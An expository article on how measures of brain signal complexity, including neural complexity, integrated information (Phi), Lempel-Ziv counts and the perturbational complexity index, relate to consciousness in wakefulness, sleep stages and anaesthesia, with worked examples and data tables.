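# Brain signal complexity and consciousness in wakefulness, deep sleep and anaesthesia

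## The states compared and the instruments that record them

Consciousness, in the broadest sense, means having any subjective experience, such as seeing a room, feeling pain or dreaming. It seems to disappear in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia, and it returns afterwards. Neuroscientists therefore compare the sleeping or anaesthetised brain with the waking one to find out what experience depends on. Neurons keep firing in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, so a loss of activity alone cannot explain the loss of experience. Several research groups instead study how the activity is organised. They ask how much parts of the brain affect one another (integration) and how much activity varies across the brain and over time (differentiation).

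Firing rates vary with the state and with the cells recorded. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, put the average firing rate of cortical neurons in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, close to that of quiet wakefulness. Some later recordings support this. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), 29 neurons in the human hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fired 1.97 times a second in slow-wave sleep and 2.28 times in waking, a difference that chance could explain. The same cells had their lowest rate, 1.81, in REM sleep, the stage in which people most often report vivid dreams.

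Other recordings show a drop in firing. *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity* (2020) reports lower average firing in non-REM sleep than in waking at every recording site in every animal, because cortical neurons stop firing during brief off-periods. Firing falls steeply under the anaesthetic propofol. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, counted 6 to 8 spikes a second in the cortex of waking macaques, 0.2 to 0.5 during the first, heavy infusion, and 1 to 2 during the lighter dose that kept the animals unconscious. The rate at the lighter dose was about a fifth of the waking rate, so the amount of firing may still be part of the explanation for propofol's effects. However, Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms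 of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviewed 119 articles and concluded that anaesthesia usually disrupts coordination without shutting the brain down globally. Propofol, for example, weakens links within frontal and parietal networks but leaves the simpler auditory and visual networks fairly intact.

### A night's sleep and five drugs

A sleeper cycles through the stages of sleep roughly every hour and a half, with most deep sleep early in the night and most REM sleep towards morning. Technicians score the stages from electrical recordings of the brain, eyes and muscles, using the features described in *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025). The percentages below are averages from *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025), a review of 69 studies in which researchers woke people and asked what they had experienced. The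 sample reports come from *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm* (Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues, 2013), a study in which researchers woke seven volunteers every 15 to 30 minutes through the night.

- **N1**, the drift into sleep: theta waves (4–7 cycles a second) replace the faster alpha rhythm of relaxed wakefulness, and 85% of awakenings yield an experience with some content, often a passing image such as a living room full of flowers and insects.
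- **N2**, the middle stage of non-REM (NREM) sleep: short bursts of 12–16 cycles a second, known as spindles, appear in the recording, and 53% of awakenings yield an experience, such as seeing a Facebook notice of a friend's engagement.
- **N3**, deep or slow-wave sleep: trains of large delta waves (0.5–4 cycles a second) dominate, and 51% of awakenings yield an experience, which may be as slight as eating bacon.
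- **REM** sleep: the brain's signal is small and fast again, the eyes dart about, the muscles go slack, and 83% of awakenings yield an experience, typically a richer one, such as exchanging stares with a giant vulture at the window.

The figure for N3 is the least settled of the four: Siclari and colleagues obtained 23%.

Under general anaesthesia, a patient is unconscious, feels no pain, forms no memories and does not move. The anaesthetist Emery Brown gives this clinical definition in Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* (2026). Brown compares the condition to a reversible coma and thinks "sleep" is the wrong word for it.

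- **Propofol**, the usual intravenous anaesthetic, strengthens the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.
- **Midazolam**, a sedative of the benzodiazepine family, also strengthens the action of GABA, and it blocks the forming of memories at modest doses.
- **Xenon**, an inhaled gas, acts largely by blocking NMDA receptors, through which the transmitter glutamate excites neurons.
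- **Dexmedetomidine** reduces the release of noradrenaline, a transmitter that promotes arousal, and produces a sedation from which a voice or a touch can often rouse the person.
- **Ketamine** blocks NMDA receptors too, but often leaves people unresponsive in the middle of vivid, dreamlike experience.

Xenon and ketamine have the same main target, but in an experiment that Kordas describes, volunteers who became unresponsive on ketamine later reported vivid experiences, while those given xenon or propofol did not. We therefore cannot tell whether experience continues just by knowing which receptor a drug blocks. Dose also matters, and volunteers in laboratory studies often receive much less than surgical patients. For example, *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* describes its volunteers' condition as similar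 to moderate sedation.

### Unresponsive, disconnected, unconscious

An unresponsive person does not react to the outside world but may still have experiences. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* cites rare cases in which a patient wakes during an operation and is aware of the surgery, but cannot show it because a muscle relaxant prevents any movement. A disconnected person has experiences that are cut off from the surroundings, as an ordinary dreamer does. An unconscious person has no experience of any kind. The everyday example is a dreamless stretch of deep sleep, though it is open to doubt for the reasons below. In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) are confident that a person is unconscious only in extreme cases such as brain death, in which the electrical recording is flat.

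Anaesthetists can test for hidden responsiveness with the isolated forearm technique. They inflate a cuff around one arm before giving the muscle relaxant, which keeps the drug from reaching that hand, and then ask the patient to squeeze. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients, or about 35%, responded while the anaesthetic was taking hold or being maintained. The rate varies considerably between studies. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that about one patient in ten responded and that none of the participants remembered the commands after surgery. If a deliberate squeeze shows consciousness, then these patients were conscious and connected, although no one could have known this from their stillness or their lack of memory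 afterwards. A squeeze may not show consciousness, however, since sleepwalkers perform complicated acts and may experience nothing, as Nilsen and colleagues point out.

### Why deep sleep and propofol passed for unconsciousness

To find what experience depends on, researchers needed to compare wakefulness with a condition without experience. N3 sleep and propofol anaesthesia seemed the best available, and it was reasonable to treat them as plainly unconscious. People in these states do not communicate, usually remember nothing afterwards, and have brain activity very different from that of someone awake. Early dream research also supported this view. Stucky recounts a large early study in which 80% of awakenings from REM sleep yielded a dream, compared with 7% from NREM sleep. The gap narrowed once investigators replaced "What were you dreaming?" with a question about what had been going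 through the sleeper's mind, which also covers stray thoughts and images.

Propofol makes dreams fade quickly from memory, so someone who wakes with nothing to report may have had no experience or may have forgotten one. In *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (2008), Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi already accepted that anaesthetics cause unresponsiveness and amnesia, but thought it harder to establish that they cause unconsciousness. The older assumption that unresponsive subjects are unconscious persists in experimental definitions. Bastos and colleagues dated "loss of consciousness" in their macaques from the moment the eyes closed and stayed closed, which is a reasonable marker for an animal that cannot report its experience but measures only behaviour.

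The handling of sleep reports can hide the same assumption. In *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, Darracq and colleagues (2018) first classed NREM sleep as mainly unconscious, citing reports of unconsciousness in 58% of awakenings from N2 and 77% from N3. Those figures match the percentages of awakenings in which the volunteers of Siclari and colleagues could not describe any content (they could in 42% from N2 and 23% from N3). But they include awakenings in which sleepers were sure they had been experiencing something and could not say what. Across that experiment, such answers (242) outnumbered answers of no experience at all (164). Darracq and colleagues also compared awakenings with and without experience within NREM sleep, which is the better test.

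Nilsen and colleagues see a danger of circular reasoning here. A theorist might notice that some feature of brain activity disappears in deep sleep, build a theory of consciousness to explain it, and then count the feature's absence in deep sleep as support for the theory, without anyone having checked whether the sleepers lacked experience.

### Correlates, and what merely comes before or after

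A neural correlate of consciousness is the brain activity that regularly accompanies experience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch's stricter definition, quoted in *The No-Report Paradigm*, is the "minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any specific conscious experience". Researchers usually look for one by comparing brain activity when people are aware of something with activity when they are not. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* explains that this comparison also picks up prerequisites, the processes that prepare for an experience, and consequences, such as storing the experience in memory or reporting it.

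*Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes an experiment that shows how one might distinguish the correlates of conscious perception from its prerequisites and consequences. The experiment compared the brain's electrical responses to stimuli that people saw and stimuli they missed, while varying what people expected and what they already held in memory. An early response, at about 100 milliseconds, differed between seen and missed stimuli only when people had no expectation of the stimulus, so it looked like a prerequisite. A late wave, the P300, was associated with seeing only when people had to store the stimulus afresh, so it was probably a consequence. The response between them, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, was associated with seeing in every condition and was the best candidate for a correlate.

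Comparing wakefulness with deep sleep (N3) also mixes consciousness with its prerequisites and consequences, on a larger scale. Arousal is a prerequisite, and its chemistry changes between the two states. Tononi likens the brainstem's arousal system to an external on-switch for the cortex. The consequences that change include the ability to form memories and to answer questions. A measure that drops between wakefulness and N3 could therefore reflect a change in any of the three.

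Researchers also separate the state of being conscious, meaning whether someone experiences anything at all, from the content of the experience, such as a face or a melody. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* describes two lines of research that grew from this distinction. Research on content keeps people awake and varies whether they notice a particular stimulus, while research on the state compares wakefulness with sleep, anaesthesia or coma. Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating consciousness*, likewise distinguish a content-specific correlate from the full correlate, which would suffice for being conscious whatever the content. Measures of brain complexity are meant to track the state, but they cannot fully separate it from content, because a person who slips from alert wakefulness into a faint thought in N2 is still conscious and experiences far less.

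### What the instruments record

No single instrument records the whole brain at the speed and scale of individual neurons. The resolution figures below are approximate and vary with the equipment.

| Instrument | What it records | Resolution in time | Resolution in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp, the sum of currents in very many cortical neurons | Milliseconds | Centimetres; deep structures barely register |
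| Electrodes inside the skull | Spikes of single neurons, and the local field potential, which is the pooled voltage of nearby tissue | A millisecond or less | Single cells to millimetres, but only where the electrodes sit |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity | Seconds; the signal peaks about five seconds after the activity | A few millimetres, across the whole brain |
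| TMS-EEG (transcranial magnetic stimulation with EEG) | The electrical response of the cortex to a magnetic pulse | Milliseconds | The pulse excites a patch of a centimetre or so; the recording has the blur of EEG |

These constraints limit what a study can conclude. Siclari and colleagues used 256 scalp electrodes and sampled the signal 500 times a second, which is ample for timing, but extra electrodes cannot undo the smearing caused by the skull. Electrodes inside the skull avoid the smearing, but the samples are tiny. Hanrahan, Greger and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Propofol on Local Field Potential Spectra*, studied two human patients and three cats. An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain at once but misses fast events. In deep sleep, neurons alternate between firing and silence about once a second, so several cycles pass before the blood-oxygen signal from the first one peaks.

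TMS-EEG differs from the others because the experimenter intervenes. When activity in two regions rises and falls together in an ordinary recording, one region may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. If a pulse to one region is followed by a response in another, this shows that the first region can affect the second. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, the experimenters waited for at least three minutes of NREM sleep, then sent single pulses into the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and recorded the responses with 60 electrodes. They then woke the sleeper with a sound, up to 16 times a night, and asked what had been going through his or her mind.

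Researchers who link consciousness to complex brain activity use these instruments in several kinds of study. Some measure the complexity of the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse, and others measure the diversity of the spontaneous electrical signal. Some use fMRI to track changing patterns of coordination between regions, or to measure how far a local burst of activity spreads. Others use drugs such as ketamine, or electrically stimulate an anaesthetised animal's brain, to separate experience, responsiveness and complexity. In awakening studies, researchers hold the stage of sleep constant and compare the moments before a report of experience with the moments before a report of none. Physiologists record from single cells and slices of living cortex, and modellers simulate networks of brain regions, to find out why complexity falls.

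## Why theories link consciousness to complex activity, and how complexity is calculated

The search for complexity in brain signals began with an argument about experience in *Consciousness and complexity* (Tononi and Edelman, 1998). Tononi and Edelman started from two features of experience that anyone can notice by introspection. First, each experience is a single whole. Someone who watches a red ball roll past experiences its colour, shape and movement together. Second, each experience is one of a vast number that the person could have had instead. They concluded that the neural process behind experience must be integrated, so that its parts quickly affect one another, and differentiated, so that it can enter very many different states.

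They called this proposal the dynamic core hypothesis. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in a review also titled *Consciousness and complexity*, restate it as two conditions. First, a group of neurons contributes to experience only if it belongs to a widespread cluster that becomes integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and whose members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Second, the cluster must be capable of many different activity patterns. If this is right, complexity should be low in NREM sleep, general anaesthesia and generalised epileptic seizures, and high in REM sleep, when people have experiences with almost no sensory input and no movement.

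Sarasso and colleagues note that people lose consciousness in deep sleep, anaesthesia and generalised seizures, although the brain's overall metabolism falls in the first two and rises in seizures. During these seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire in step, so the activity is plentiful and widespread but has little variety.

### From features of experience to features of the brain

A process need not share the features of the experience it produces. The brain activity behind the taste of a lemon is not sour, so we cannot assume that the activity behind a unified and specific experience is itself unified and specific.

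The step is fairly secure for differentiation. Most neuroscientists assume that any difference between two experiences comes with some difference in the brain. If so, a brain capable of a million distinguishable experiences needs at least a million distinguishable states. However, a recording contains only the states the brain entered during that time, which may be a small part of its range. For example, someone who stares at a blank wall for a minute is conscious throughout but may have much the same experience the whole time.

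The step is weaker for integration, because a unified experience could logically arise from several processes that have no effect on one another. The support is empirical. *An information integration theory of consciousness* cites patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Tononi thinks each half then has its own private experience. He also points to the cerebellum, which contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes very little to experience, judging by what happens when people lose it. Patches of the cerebellum work largely independently of one another. Both cases fit the requirement of integration, but the cerebellum differs from the cortex in other ways, and we can infer what a disconnected hemisphere experiences only from its behaviour.

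Even a sound argument would show only that consciousness requires integration and differentiation. These may not be sufficient, in which case low complexity would count against consciousness, but high complexity would leave the question open. Scott and Carhart-Harris (2019), in *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, suggest that complexity may be an "explanatory correlate" of awareness, a property that accompanies the neural processes behind awareness and helps to make sense of them. They do not assume that complexity causes awareness, and they say that a way of raising the brain's complexity without raising awareness would count against a link.

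### Neural complexity

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had already defined a numerical measure of the two requirements in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They reasoned that in a system that meets both, small groups of units should be nearly independent and large groups far from independent.

Their formula uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about which state a system is in. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the state of one group reduces uncertainty about another:

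MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Two unrelated coins share 0 bits, while a coin and a perfect copy of it share 1 bit. To find the neural complexity of n units, we take every subset of size k, calculate its mutual information with all the remaining units, and average the results. We then add up these averages for each size from 1 to half the system:

C = Σ ⟨MI(subset of size k; the rest)⟩, for k = 1, 2, …, n/2

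The sum stops at subsets half the size of the system because larger subsets would repeat divisions already counted. Three systems of four binary units illustrate the formula.

- **Four independent units.** Each unit is a separate fair coin. No subset carries any information about the rest, so the total is 0 bits.
- **Four copies of one bit.** A single unit shares 1 bit with the other three, and any two units share 1 bit with the other two. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.
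- **Two independent pairs of copies.** Units 1 and 2 always match, units 3 and 4 always match, and the pairs have nothing to do with each other. A single unit shares 1 bit with the rest, because its twin is there. There are six subsets of two units. Two of these are complete pairs, which share 0 bits with the rest, and the other four contain one unit from each pair and share 2 bits. The average is 8/6, or about 1.33, so the total is about 2.33 bits.

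The measure's inventors intended independent units to score zero. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes complexity as following an inverted U, low when all units are independent or all are synchronised and highest somewhere in between. But the two unconnected pairs score highest of the three systems here, although we could separate the pairs from each other without losing anything.

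The problem grows with the size of the system. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) proves that a rescaled version of the measure is additive, meaning that the score of unconnected systems taken together is the sum of their separate scores. By its formulas, 100 copies of one coin score just under 1 bit, while 50 unconnected pairs score nearly 17. The paper also describes a system of three units in which the third is on only when the first two differ. Any two of these units are independent, but any two determine the third, so the system is a simple example of differentiation combined with integration. The 1994 formula gives it 1 bit, the same as three copies of a single coin.

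Tononi and Edelman's 1998 proposal partly avoided this problem because it required a functional cluster as well as high complexity, and two unconnected pairs would count as two clusters.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi developed from these ideas, deals with the problem by using a system's weakest division instead of averaging over all divisions. The last column of the table gives the mutual information across the division where the two sides share the least.

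| Four binary units | Total entropy | Neural complexity | Shared across the weakest division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four copies of one bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 2 bits | about 2.33 bits | 0 bits |

In the 2004 paper, Tononi explains the reasoning with a photodiode and a camera sensor. A photodiode that detects whether a screen is lit has two states, so it generates 1 bit of information. A person who sees the screen light up rules out darkness and also every frame of every film that the screen could have shown. A camera sensor made of a million photodiodes is highly differentiated too, because it has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. But it is not integrated at all, because its photodiodes do not affect one another, and the camera would work just as well if someone sawed them apart.

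The theory's measure of integrated information is Φ (phi). In the 2004 version, one calculates it as follows:

1. Divide the units into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, which amounts to trying every possible pattern, and measure how many bits of that variation appear in B.
3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the lowest total relative to the capacity of its smaller part. Φ is the total across that division.

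Injecting noise into some units shows whether they affect the others or merely match them. Suppose four units match only because an outside signal drives them all. Their mutual information is 1 bit however the set is divided, but noise injected into one unit has no effect on the others, so Φ is 0. If the units form two pairs, and the two units in each pair drive each other, Φ is 2 bits for each pair and 0 for the set of four. Tononi calls a set of units a complex if its Φ is above zero and it is not part of a larger set with a higher Φ. According to the theory, complexes are the subjects of experience.

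The 2023 version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, keeps the principle but changes the mathematics. *System Integrated Information* describes how to cut the connections between a system's parts and measure how much this changes what the system specifies about its own causes and effects. Proponents of IIT now hold that an experience is identical to such a cause–effect structure.

Φ should fall in deep sleep. Each off-period reduces integration by interrupting the chain of causes and effects between cortical neurons, and reduces differentiation by leaving those neurons with few available states. Φ should recover in REM sleep, and a sleeper who dreams in N3 should still have a complex with fairly high Φ somewhere in the brain.

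Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, tested this with existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. Onoda sorted the neurons in each recording into four groups and, for each short time window, marked a group as 1 if any of its neurons fired and 0 if none did. The four groups together have 16 possible states, and Onoda calculated Φ from how often one state followed another. In the mice, with a window of 50 milliseconds, Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in waking, and within NREM sleep it was much lower during off-periods.

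The support for IIT is weaker than this suggests. When Onoda randomly deleted spikes until firing rates were equal in all states, the difference in Φ between NREM sleep and waking in the visual cortex was no longer statistically significant. Even after this correction, Φ there was lower in REM sleep than in waking, which fits poorly with the idea that Φ recovers when animals dream. Results from the rats' frontal cortex were closer to the prediction. With windows of about a quarter of a second and equal firing rates, Φ was clearly lower in NREM than in REM sleep, but only marginally lower than in waking. With windows under 100 milliseconds, it was higher in NREM sleep than in the other two states. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* (Onoda and Akama, 2024) reports that measures of Φ from human fMRI data fell as sleep progressed, but only under some analysis conditions.

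### Global neuronal workspace theory

Global neuronal workspace theory explains consciousness in terms of what the brain does with information. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* summarises an early version by the psychologist Bernard Baars, in which specialised sensory systems process information in parallel and a global workspace brings the results together. Later versions locate this workspace in neurons with long-range connections, especially in the frontal and parietal cortex. Information becomes conscious when the activity that carries it suddenly spreads through this network, an event called ignition. The network then broadcasts the information to systems for memory, speech, planning and action. Even elaborate processing stays unconscious if it never reaches the workspace.

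Under global workspace theory, a sound may still cause a response in the auditory cortex of a person in dreamless deep sleep, but the response should stay local or die out. In a dream, activity that starts within the brain would have to ignite the workspace. Experimenters can look for ignition by measuring how far a response spreads.

Both theories therefore predict that long-range coordination fails in dreamless deep sleep, so finding such a failure does not favour either one. They differ over sleepers who have experiences. On the workspace theory, even a faint dream needs a broadcast, whereas on IIT it needs a complex with enough integrated information, whether or not anything reaches the systems for memory and speech. Differentiation also matters more directly to IIT. The workspace theory requires that many different contents could enter the workspace, but one is enough for a person to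 be conscious at a given moment.

### The objection that IIT is untestable

Critics of IIT object that no one can test it, partly for practical reasons. Four units can be divided in two in 7 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each added unit, so 300 units allow about 10 to the power of 90 divisions. This is why Onoda worked with four groups of neurons, and why no one can calculate Φ for a human brain. Researchers use substitutes instead, so when a prediction fails, a defender of the theory can always blame the substitute. *Measuring Integrated Information* compares several substitutes, which all rely on the weakest division but differ in how they quantify what the division loses.

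Φ also depends on how one describes the units. In one simple network, the 2004 version of Φ increases with the number of units if we describe each unit by the sum of its inputs, but never exceeds 2 bits if we record only whether that sum is positive or negative. The network behaves identically under both descriptions. IIT's rule for such cases is to use the description that gives the highest Φ, but this rule gives no definite answer when Φ can increase without limit.

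Tononi accepts that consciousness is graded and that people could build conscious artefacts. The most serious part of the objection is that a very simple device with a small Φ would then have a very small amount of experience, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could show otherwise.

Defenders reply that IIT makes claims about brains that could prove false: that the cerebellum contributes almost nothing to experience, that cutting the corpus callosum divides a mind, and that integrated information falls in dreamless sleep. Its supporters have also joined adversarial collaborations, in which proponents of rival theories test their predictions on shared data. The Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT against the workspace theory in *Nature* in 2025, and the Cirelli-Tononi Lab lists it among its publications.

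The reply works for the claims about brains but not for the claim that experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, because someone who thought integration was merely necessary for consciousness would also expect Φ to fall in dreamless sleep.

### A large repertoire of changing states

Some researchers think a conscious brain keeps moving between temporary arrangements, in which some regions coordinate their activity for a while, then separate and join others. They call this metastability. A brain would lack it if it stayed in one arrangement or if its regions never coordinated.

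Ugail and Howard (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*, calculate metastability in a common way. At each moment, they measure how closely the rhythms at different electrodes are in step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Metastability is the standard deviation of this value over time, so it is close to zero if the rhythms are always in step or always out of step. In one run of artificial EEG signals, it was 0.242 for waking, 0.177 for NREM sleep and 0.001 for a seizure. They designed the artificial states to differ in this way, so the figures illustrate the measure and are not evidence about brains.

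Sarasso and colleagues connect metastability with criticality, the idea that a system's states vary most near the boundary between order and disorder. The whole system settles into one pattern if the interactions between regions are too strong, and breaks up into many independent clusters if they are too weak.

This view is close to Tononi and Edelman's, but it focuses on the states a brain actually visits rather than those it could enter. This makes the person staring at a blank wall harder to explain. Supporters can answer that brain activity keeps changing even when experience seems constant, but they must then explain which changes matter for experience.

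*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026), a review, concludes that conscious experience goes with a restricted set of brain states, which vary along relatively few dimensions. This is still compatible with the repertoire view, because a few dimensions can allow a very large number of states. Colours, for example, vary only in hue, saturation and brightness, yet people can distinguish an enormous number of them. But if Smith is right, the most varied activity possible would not be the best basis for consciousness, because such activity is random and so is not restricted in this way.

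### Counting patterns: the Lempel-Ziv algorithm

Many studies of brain signals use a simpler measure, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It counts how many new patterns appear as one reads through a string of symbols, and related methods compress computer files. To apply it to an EEG, researchers first turn the signal into zeros and ones. Ugail and Howard, for example, write 1 when the signal's strength is above its median and 0 when it is below.

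The algorithm then reads the string from left to right and cuts off a "word" as soon as it reaches a sequence that has not occurred before. Take the string 0001101001000101, which divides into six words:

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

The first symbol is always a word, so the first word is 0. The next symbol, 0, has already occurred. So has 00, since an earlier occurrence may overlap the new one, but 001 is new and becomes the second word. After that, 1 has already occurred but 10 has not, so 10 is the third word. The words 100 and 1000 are found in the same way. The final 101 has occurred before, but it counts as a word because the string ends there.

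An alternating string of the same length, 0101010101010101, has only three words: 0, 1, and the remaining 14 digits, which repeat what came before. A string of sixteen zeros has two words, the first 0 and the remaining 15.

Longer strings contain more words, so researchers normalise the count c by the length n:

normalised complexity = c × log₂(n) / n

For a very long random string with equal numbers of zeros and ones, c approaches n / log₂(n), so the normalised score approaches 1. When n is 16, n / log₂(n) is 4, so the six-word string scores 6/4 = 1.5, the alternating string 0.75 and the string of zeros 0.5. A short string can score above 1 because the formula describes a limit that only long strings approach. Few sequences have occurred near the beginning of any string, so new words come quickly, and the leftover piece at the end can add one more. Low scores also depend on length. A string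 of 10,000 zeros still has two words, but its normalised score is only about 0.003. Comparisons are therefore safest between recordings of equal length.

Random noise scores highest because later symbols can't be predicted from earlier ones. Each new sequence soon differs from everything before it, so the noise is divided into many short words. In long recordings, the score rises with the entropy of the signal. If we recorded the three systems of four units for a long time, with fresh coin tosses at every moment, the four copies would score lowest and the four independent units highest, even though the independent units are unconnected and have a neural complexity of 0.

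The Lempel-Ziv count therefore measures diversity, not integration. Scott and Carhart-Harris interpret it this way for spontaneous EEG. In Onoda's mice, the entropy of the four-group states was higher in NREM sleep than in waking, while Φ was lower, so diversity and integration can change in opposite directions in real neurons.

A high count may also come from noise in the recording. Of the 182 studies of complexity and consciousness that Sarasso and colleagues found, 159 only observed brain activity, so researchers had to infer from the signals whether regions were interacting. They can measure integration more directly by disturbing the brain and applying the count to its response, as in the perturbational complexity index (PCI), because a local disturbance produces a complex response only if its effects spread. In *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex,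 statistical stimuli*, Górska, Rupp and colleagues (2020) used a change in a sound as the disturbance and interpreted the resulting index as reflecting both integration and differentiation.

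## Stimulating the cortex and measuring the complexity of its response

A magnetic pulse to the cortex of a waking person sets off activity that spreads to distant regions, but in NREM sleep the response to the same pulse dies out close to where it began. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, showed this in six volunteers who kept their eyes closed as they passed from wakefulness into NREM sleep. The researchers aimed the pulses at the right premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements and connects to many other areas. They gave a pulse about every two seconds, too weak to make a muscle twitch, and recorded the response with 60 electrodes.

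In wakefulness, the response began at about 15 milliseconds. Fast waves of 20 to 35 cycles a second followed during the first 100 milliseconds, and slower ones continued until about 300 milliseconds. The site of strongest activity moved back and forth among the premotor and prefrontal areas of both hemispheres, and in some volunteers it reached the parietal cortex. In NREM sleep, the first wave was stronger, twice as large in one volunteer, but the response soon ended. The strongest activity stayed in the stimulated area in all six people. The response in N1 was between those in wakefulness and NREM sleep. It crossed to the matching area of the other hemisphere within a few tens of milliseconds, but it did not last and did not reach prefrontal or parietal areas.

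The strong first wave shows that the sleeping cortex still reacts to the pulse, but it fails to pass the activity on. A sound or a touch would have been a poorer test, because in sleep the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, may filter them before they reach the cortex. Ordinary EEG recordings would also have been misleading. Signals from distant regions stay correlated in NREM sleep, and some correlations grow stronger, so an observer might conclude that integration survives. The pulses showed that regions can stay correlated after they have largely lost the ability to affect one another.

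Massimini and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which people woken from NREM sleep early in the night often reported little or nothing. They did not compare sleepers who were having experiences with those having none.

The distance a response travels is also not enough to tell the two states apart. A strong enough pulse makes a sleeper's cortex respond with a slow wave that covers much of the brain, so a measure of spread alone would give deep sleep a high score. Researchers needed a measure that would be low both for a response that stays local and for one that is widespread but much the same everywhere.

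### From a pulse to a number

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity of the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse. The calculation has six steps.

1. Stimulate one spot on the cortex 150 to 200 times and average the EEG responses. Activity that has nothing to do with the pulse differs from one trial to the next, so most of it cancels out.
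2. Use a model of the head to estimate which patches of cortex produced the voltages at the scalp at each moment.
3. Compare the current in each patch with its level before the pulse, and keep only the values that are too large to put down to chance.
4. Write the result as a matrix, with a row for each patch and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. A cell is 1 if the patch was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not.
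5. Count the words in the matrix with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm.
6. Normalise the count for the size of the matrix and for the proportion of ones in it.

If c is the count, L the number of cells and p the fraction of cells that are 1, the formula is:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the source entropy, which equals 1 when half the cells are ones and about 0.29 when 5% are. A random matrix with few ones has long runs of zeros and therefore fewer words than a random matrix with equal numbers of each. Dividing by H corrects for this, so both score close to 1 if they are large enough. PCI therefore depends mainly on how the activity is arranged and very little on how much of it there is.

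Two invented responses, each of 1,000 patches over 100 moments, show why both kinds of simple response score low. In the first, every patch switches on at the eleventh moment and off after the fortieth. Once the algorithm has read the first row and the start of the second, everything else is a copy, so it divides all 100,000 cells into just 5 words. H is 0.88, and PCI is about 0.001. In the second, only the first ten patches respond, at the same moments as before. There are 6 words, H is only 0.03, and PCI is about 0.03. PCI rises towards 1 only if many patches respond at different times and each row is hard to predict from the one before.

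Real responses are never this regular, so real scores are higher. In one volunteer, Casali and colleagues obtained a PCI of 0.51 in wakefulness, when the response was widespread and varied. In NREM sleep, a pulse of the same strength caused a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A pulse nearly twice as strong caused a slow wave that kept many regions active for a few hundred milliseconds, but PCI was only 0.23. The stronger pulse also went to a different part of the cortex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength, but it shows that PCI can stay low when a response is large and widespread.

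PCI is also useful for the person staring at a blank wall, because it measures how the cortex can respond to a pulse, whatever the cortex is already doing. It is therefore better described as an index of the brain's capacity for experience than of what someone is experiencing at a given moment.

PCI is not an estimate of Φ, the quantity in integrated information theory, because calculating it does not involve finding the weakest division of the system. If the two hemispheres had no effect on each other, a pulse to one could still cause a complex response within that hemisphere. A high PCI therefore shows that the pulse reached a set of regions that interact in varied ways, but not whether that set includes the whole brain.

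### Healthy volunteers awake, asleep and anaesthetised

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 32 healthy people while they were awake, and for 24 of them also during NREM sleep or under one of three anaesthetics.

| State | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
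| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, intermediate sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
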